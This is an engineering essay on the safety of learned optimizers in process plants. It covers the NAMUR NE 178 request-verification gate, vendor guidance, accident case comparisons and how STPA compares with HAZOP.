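NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has proposed a standard gate for requests from outside. NAMUR lists the recommendation, NE 178, Verification of Request, with the date 10 March 2025. The gate is part of the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), which leaves a plant's existing control system in place and adds a separate path for monitoring and optimization. Data leave the control system through a one-way link, and requests can come back only through the gate.

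The announcement of NE 178 by the trade fair Valve World Expo names five steps, and two research prototypes fill in the details. Pakala and Diedrich, in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept using Pro-Active Asset Administration*, worked from a description of the draft and used a simple water tank. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System for Secure and Plausible Control*, built a gate for a modular laboratory plant. On the example column, suppose the vendor's optimizer asks to raise the steam from 10.2 to 10.4 t/h on a hot day, when the moving limit is 10.3. The request would go through these steps:

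1. Authentication and authorization: the gate checks the sender's certificate and password, then checks whether this sender may change the steam. The vendor might have permission for steam and pressure but not for feed.
2. Verification: the gate tests the request against true-or-false rules that the plant has written, for example that it contains a value and a unit. The plant could add rules about its age and model version.
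3. Mapping: the gate translates "column steam" into the right setpoint in the DCS, so the vendor never needs the plant's internal names.
4. Acceptance: the gate checks that the plant is ready for the change. The steam loop must be in automatic, the SIS must not have tripped, and an operator must be present if the rules require one.
5. Mapping verification: the gate works out the new value and compares it with the permitted range. Since 10.4 is above 10.3, it rejects the request.

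The results of an STPA fit naturally into the last step. In Pakala and Diedrich's example, an outside program sends a request to shut the tank's inlet valve, and the gate rejects it if the water is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum levels. This rule describes an unsafe control action and its context. A plant could turn much of its table of unsafe control actions into similar rules.

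However, a gate can check only the requests it receives. Of the 18 unsafe control actions listed for the example column, eight concern a command that is missing, late or stopped too soon. If the condenser weakens and the optimizer sends nothing, the gate has nothing to reject, and the DCS still has to cut the steam by itself.

Both prototypes also apply either all of a request or none of it. If a request combines a lower pressure with less steam, the gate will not flood the column by lowering the pressure alone. But if the pressure change fails its check, the gate rejects the steam cut too. The vendor should therefore send an urgent steam cut as a separate request.

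Zhao and colleagues count a sixth step in NE 178, between mapping and acceptance, in which requests wait in a queue. They chose a database that keeps the queue through a power failure so that no request gets lost. Losing a setpoint request would often be better, because a value from before a power failure probably won't suit the restart. A request can also specify a relative change. A 2% increase takes steam flow from 10.0 to 10.2 t/h, but if the operator cuts the flow to 9.5 while the request waits, the increase takes it to 9.7. The plant can edit the rules, so it could make requests expire.

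In this prototype, an optimizer installed on the gate's own hardware skips the first step because only the gate's manager can install it there. That reason would no longer hold if a vendor could update the optimizer remotely.

### What the sender learns from a rejection

According to Valve World Expo, the gate tells the sender the status of its request without revealing internal information about the plant. Withholding this information makes attacks harder and protects the plant's know-how. In the version that Pakala and Diedrich describe, a sender that fails authentication gets no reply. This gives an attacker no hints, but a legitimate optimizer whose certificate has expired isn't told why it was refused either, and the vendor may mistake the silence for a lost connection.

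In the steam example, the optimizer receives the gate's refusal of 10.4 t/h but no information about the 10.3 limit or the condenser's poor performance. Its process model still predicts that 10.4 is best, so it may send the same request every five minutes all afternoon. The gate has kept the column safe, but the optimizer's mistake remains, and the request could get through if someone later raises the limit by accident.

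Hiding the limit also achieves little, since a sender could ask for 10.3 next and see the gate accept it. The plant could publish the current setpoint and limit through NOA's outward link and add a short reason to each rejection, such as "above current limit" or "loop in manual". These reasons reveal almost nothing about how the control system works, so they seem compatible with the aim of NE 178. With this information, the optimizer could plan within the real limit, and the vendor's engineers could see that their model is too optimistic about the condenser.

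### Use in plants

There is little public evidence that plants use NE 178. Yokogawa's undated blog post *Verification of Request* describes three demonstrators from 2017 and 2018 that sent diagnoses of valves and sensors back to the control system. They guided operators but did not change setpoints, and according to the post, no complete commercial implementation existed at the time. Zhao and colleagues report that practical work is still limited and mostly confined to proprietary products, such as those of ABB and Emerson.

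Work on the wider architecture continues. Industrial Production Worldwide's *Cooperation on the open standard Namur Open Architecture NOA has been initiated* (2025) reports plans for a pilot plant and later certification tests. According to ifak's *NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) Workshop in Mannheim*, a joint working group first met in December 2025 to plan specifications and test strategies for 2026. None of these accounts mentions a production plant that accepts setpoints through an NE 178 gate. Some plants may do so without publicity, but for now a plant should treat NE 178 as a sensible design with little operating history. A plant can build most of the same checks in its DCS without waiting for certified products.

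### What the agencies advise on vendors

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers the contract as well as the technology. It advises owners to:

- require explicit details of a product's AI features and of where its models run
- have the vendor disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to the usual security flaws
- set rules for how the vendor may use and store the plant's data
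- ask whether the product can work on site or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud
- keep control over when AI features are on or off

The duty to disclose faults could be especially valuable, because if the vendor finds at one refinery that its model does not account for a pump, every other customer with a similar model needs to know. But the agencies' list of demands does not include notice before a model or its settings change, so meeting those demands would not have prevented the unannounced change to the butane target. A plant should add a requirement for such notice to the contract.

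The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the vendor has no standing access to the control network. This suits advisory use, but closed-loop control also requires setpoints to return to the plant. The plant's gate could fetch the latest setpoint from the vendor's server every five minutes, so that the plant opens every connection. Fetching only the latest value would also prevent the burst of eight stored requests.

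The guidance calls for mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails, and for thresholds that trigger the return. It also calls for incident plans that include ways to bypass or replace the AI. A plant can test these measures by deliberately disconnecting the vendor for a few hours during a quiet shift. If the operators struggle to run the column during the test, they would do worse in a real outage on a hot day.

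### Who decides when plant and vendor disagree

The guidance has no rule for disputes. Under it, humans are responsible for safety, and owners should define everyone's role in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

The answer is clearer in the Buncefield case, at least under British law. Hertfordshire Oil Storage could choose how to carry out its duties as operator, but the Competent Authority stresses that it could not delegate them. The court fined it £1.45 million and fined Total even more. Two contractors, Motherwell and TAV, were also among the five companies convicted, although Motherwell's fine was only £1,000. HSE's *Buncefield response* gives the total for all five as almost £10 million in fines and costs. A plant that hires a vendor to run its optimizer should therefore expect to remain responsible for the column, and the vendor may share the blame.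 Courts in other countries may divide responsibility differently.

Lawyers can settle liability later, but a disagreement during a shift needs a faster rule. The chiller plants had a good one: either side could stop the agent, but only the site could turn it back on. If the operator believes that the cooling is weakening and the vendor's engineer insists that the estimate is right, the operator's lower steam limit stands and the engineers examine the data the next day. If the operator was wrong, the plant has lost a few hours of savings. If the vendor is worried instead, it stops sending setpoints and the column returns to conventional control, even if the plant's staff would rather keep the savings.

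The vendor contract must not make it expensive to stop the optimizer. At Buncefield, the pipelines that the supervisors could not control got priority over the one they could, because of fear of a financial penalty. A contract that guarantees the vendor a minimum number of closed-loop hours could similarly make operators hesitate to stop the optimizer.

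## What the cases share, where they differ and what STPA adds

At Buncefield, stopping the fuel could require phoning another terminal, and at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague before they would stop the AI. The table compares such details for four learned optimizers and four accidents. D marks details that companies or investigators have documented, I marks those that can reasonably be inferred, and U marks those that nobody has disclosed.

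| Case | What the controller commands | Who can override it | Missing feedback | Conflict | Protection below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | Two valve positions (D) | Operators, by stopping the model (D) | Reason for an unusual valve move (I) | None if operators stop the model first (I) | Rule-based limits, interlocks (D) |
| Kawasaki crude unit | 13 valves (D) | Unclear for a single valve (U) | Which valves the AI has lost (U) | Operator and AI on linked valves (I) | Limits on the AI's output (D), separate trips (I) |
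| Two chiller plants | Setpoints and which machines run (D) | Site operator, building system provider or DeepMind (D) | Changes that the building system makes to commands (I) | Constraints that together left no permitted action (D) | Building system's checks, Trane's controller (D) |
| Big West debutanizer | Reboiler heat, reflux temperature (D) | Operators (D) | Limits that lower layers are holding (U) | With an MPC, if the column has one (U) | SIS not described (U) |
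| Institute, 2008 | Interlocks hold the feed valve shut (D) | Operators, through supervisors' logins (D) | Methomyl content of the vessel (D) | Operators opened the valve that the interlocks held shut (D) | Relief system, too small without the interlocks (D) |
| Texas City, 2005 | Operators set feed and outlet themselves (D) | Operators already in control (D) | True level (D) | A high level protected the furnace but risked overfilling (D) | Relief valves, open vent stack (D) |
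| Milford Haven, 1994 | Operators run the column through the DCS (I) | Operators already in control (I) | True valve position (D) | Keeping the unit running or shutting it down (D) | Relief system and a flare line that broke (D) |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Flow into the tank, from elsewhere (D) | Supervisors, by phone or a neighbour's call point (D) | Flow rate, true level (D) | Outside pipelines had priority (D) | High-level switch, disabled (D) |

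All five U's are in the rows for learned optimizers. Investigators can demand records after an accident, whereas companies choose what to publish about a success. The table can't show how often a missing signal leads to harm, because it leaves out every plant that has run for decades with the same gap. None of the accidents involved a learned optimizer, so their lessons apply to learned optimizers only by analogy.

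### Patterns across the cases

In three of the accidents, a protection existed on paper or on a screen but did not work. The relief system at Institute depended on bypassed interlocks, a safety review at Texas City relied on an alarm that had jammed, and nobody had connected the stop button at Buncefield. No public record shows the same fault at a plant with a learned optimizer. The most likely equivalent is a limit that uses the same measurement as the optimizer, like the example column's moving steam limit when the plant diverted cooling water.

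Commands that changed on the way to the equipment are documented only at the chiller plants. A clamp, an MPC or a request gate could also change commands to the example column, but that column is invented, so it is unclear how common the problem is in industry. Engineers could check their own plant with little effort by comparing a month of requested setpoints with the setpoints in force. If even 1% of the example column's 8,640 monthly steam writes differed, they would have about 86 examples to investigate.

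Authority is the easiest of these problems to fix, since a plant can agree on a rule like the chiller plants' before any upset.

### Differences that change the risk

The speeds of the accidents are hard to compare because they developed slowly for hours and then quickly. The vessel at Institute, for example, took in waste for 14 hours but burst eight minutes after its alarm. An independent check during the slow phase would have helped more there, and at Texas City and Buncefield, than a faster response at the end. A loss of cooling water on the example column has no slow phase.

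The amount of energy involved also matters, as does whether stopping the input stops the hazard. Switching off a chiller agent leaves a building slightly warm at worst, and cutting the steam to a column removes its main source of heat. At Institute, closing the feed valve late would have left a vessel full of methomyl that was already heating itself. An off switch for an optimizer gives much less protection on a process like that.

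Direct valve control, as at Yokkaichi, is harder to hand over than setpoint control because no control loop keeps working when the optimizer stops. But its commands are easier to trace because they can change in fewer places.

A fixed model becomes less accurate as the equipment fouls, so it needs an expiry date, which engineers can often estimate from maintenance records of the fouling rate. Retraining the model every day avoids this error but introduces another, because the model can learn from a faulty sensor overnight. Each retrained version therefore needs a test before release.

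### How STPA compares with other methods

The most useful comparison in the process industry comes from a fertilizer plant. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how a qualified HAZOP team analyzed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before startup and produced 436 actions. The team did not identify the need to cut off a seal gas supply when a reactor called the methanator tripped, and the plant later had a hydrogen fire. An STPA team then analyzed the same system using only information from before startup, without knowing about the fire. It had less than half the people and time and knew the system less well, but it identified the fire's causes and the corrective actions.

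According to Leveson, the HAZOP did not adequately cover missing feedback, conflicting commands from several controllers, or automatic mode changes that confuse operators. These are the faults a learned optimizer is most likely to add to a plant.

However, the test concerned a fire that the HAZOP was already known to have missed, so STPA could not do worse on it. Leveson, who developed STPA, doesn't report how many recommendations it produced, to compare with the 436, or how many hazards only the HAZOP found. One incident is also a very small sample. If HAZOP finds half of all hidden flaws and STPA three-quarters, a study would need nearly 60 flaws per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

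STPA and HAZOP performed more evenly in a comparison that did not involve a known accident. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, had three researchers apply STPA and two others apply HAZOP to a planned fleet of driverless container carriers. The analyses took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios, because many of the hazards involved late or misordered commands, and HAZOP has guide words for those. STPA better covered cases where the system works as designed and still causes harm. The teams exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their results more alike, and the study had no list of real flaws to score them against.

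Heikkilä and colleagues also object to the STPA handbook's claim that, in all the comparisons made, STPA has found every scenario that older methods found, and more. The handbook cites no studies directly in support. Rodríguez and Díaz provide something close to a counterexample. They applied STPA to an oil vaporiser from the HAZOP standard and cut the table from 81 combinations to 27. Their analysis led to the same warning about low oil flow as the HAZOP, and it also showed which valve to close to reach the nearest safe state. But the HAZOP guide words "other than" had prompted the HAZOP team to ask what would happen if water entered instead of oil, which the STPA had not covered. Rodríguez and Díaz point out that an analyst could add "water is present" as a hazard, but someone has to think of it first. A question about composition would have been worth asking at Institute, where the waste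 contained nearly twice the expected methomyl.

The largest trial took place at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes seminars and workshops attended by 59 staff. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight people analyzed two real nuclear systems without being told that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked flaws in them. Every group found real flaws, and teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results. The trial shows that newcomers can learn the method quickly, but not that STPA beats the alternatives, because no group used another method on the same systems with the same instruction to look for design flaws. Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, was also the principal investigator.

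In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work out how each part could fail and what would follow. This can miss causes other than failed parts, as Leveson illustrates with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a catalyst change when the ethylbenzene unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. The protective devices had worked as designed, so a list of failed parts would have missed most of what happened.

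### Objections and replies

STPA does not estimate likelihoods, and plant managers need those to choose which improvements to fund on a limited budget. In the example column, raising the pressure from 11 to 12 bar made the hazardous event about seven times as frequent. STPA could identify the extra demands on the trip, but not how much more frequent the event would become. HAZOP does not estimate probabilities either, as Heikkilä and colleagues note, but process plants have long followed it with methods that do.

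Leveson replies that software does not fail at random as a pump does, but does what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. This is a fair point about failure rates, but engineers can often use plant records to estimate how frequently an unsafe situation identified by STPA arises. Suppose operators cut the steam four times a year for a reason that no sensor detects, the optimizer always reverses the cut, and one reversal in ten overloads the condenser. Engineers can then estimate an average of one overload every two and a half years without a failure rate for the software.

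Idaho National Laboratory's *Redundancy guided System theoretic Hazard* (2024) goes further and estimates the probability of software failure. Its method uses the chance of human error during development and is meant for new systems with little operating history. The method may suit a learned optimizer less well, because many of its errors come from the data it learned from rather than from programming mistakes.

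A second objection is that the result depends on who does the analysis. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* compared STPA with two related methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between them. The NRC's staff also listed dependence on the analysts' competence as an uncertainty. HAZOP depends heavily on its facilitator too, but Heikkilä and colleagues found that STPA requires participants to have a much better understanding of the method.

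Teams of analysts find more flaws than individuals do. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals performed poorly with a related method, but that their pooled results were much more accurate. If four analysts each independently found 40% of the flaws, together they would find 87%. In practice analysts are not independent, especially if they took the same course or work for the same vendor, so a plant should include a night-shift operator on the team.

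STPA also produces long lists. Kim and Lundteigen's 129 unsafe control actions for one compressor would take days to review, and STPA has no rule for deciding which to tackle first. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, ranked its scenarios by how much they interested the local department, and acknowledges that this is subjective. But HAZOP lists can be long too, as the fertilizer plant's 436 actions show. One fix can cover many rows, so grouping rows by remedy gives a more useful list than ranking them one by one. On the example column, a DCS that keeps the steam below the condenser's capacity deals with five of the nine unsafe steam commands (ST-1, ST-3, ST-6, ST-7 and ST-8).

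Hindsight is a more serious difficulty. Anyone who knows that the Texas City level reading was false can draw a control loop and mark the faulty feedback, but before the accident that scenario would have been one among dozens. At Moerdijk, everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, and an STPA team from the same plant would probably have believed it too. The worry is realistic, because the steel plant study by Larit and colleagues, which did not start from a known accident, left out a scenario much like Texas City's. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues call for more evidence that systems-based accident analysis works, including the version built on STPA's accident model, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*

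The fertilizer plant and NRC trials answer part of this objection, because the analysts did not know what had gone wrong. Leveson also suggests recording the assumptions behind a design and checking them whenever something changes. The catalyst at Moerdijk had passed tests with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. A written assumption could have prompted a new test, but people seldom write down what they take for granted.

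Finally, STPA does not look inside a neural network. None of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed analyzed anything smaller than a whole component. Road vehicles were the most common subject, none of the systems listed was a process plant, and only four papers produced test cases. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how well STPA works for a learned optimizer on a column. Methods other than extensions of STPA can also look inside a network. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to an underwater vehicle's image recognition, from the hardware down to the layers of the model. At the level of model development, the guide word "less" means too little data rather than, for example, too little water.

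Protecting the plant often doesn't require looking inside the model, because a steam limit in the DCS works whatever the model's weights are. But the objection that STPA doesn't look inside holds for performance. An STPA of the simulated vinyl acetate plant would have listed "the process model is wrong" as a possible cause of poor operating points, but only numerical tests could show which of the six kinds of model to trust.

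### What control engineers would have found anyway

Much of the advice for the example column needs no STPA.

| Finding | Would ordinary practice have reached it? |
|---|---|
| Layers need different speeds, and setpoints should track the value in force | Yes, through standard control design |
| The steam limit should follow the condenser's capacity | Yes, through a heat balance |
| Comparing flows can expose a false level reading | Yes; HSE recommended it after Milford Haven |
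| The SIS must be independent of the DCS | Yes, through IEC 61511 |
| The relief system at Institute depended on the interlocks | Probably, if reviewers checked whether the safeguards were independent |
| The optimizer can reverse an operator's steam cut | Probably, if the review covered people's commands as well as loops |
| The optimizer may have no safe setpoint left, so the operator must cut the feed | Less likely |
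| Operators may be unsure whether they are allowed to stop the optimizer | Less likely |
| Releasing or withholding a model can itself be unsafe | Less likely |

These are judgements, and a good control engineer might move some of the last three rows up. "Would have reached it" is also a weaker claim than "reached it", as the missing mass balance at Texas City shows.

The lower rows of the table involve people, companies or decisions about the model, which engineers don't usually put on a control drawing. Rodríguez and Díaz likewise found that STPA and HAZOP differ least at the level of valves and basic loops. A plant that already has a sound HAZOP could therefore start its STPA with the five rows of the reference control structure that pair the optimizer with the vendor, the engineers, the operators, the control layers below and the SIS.
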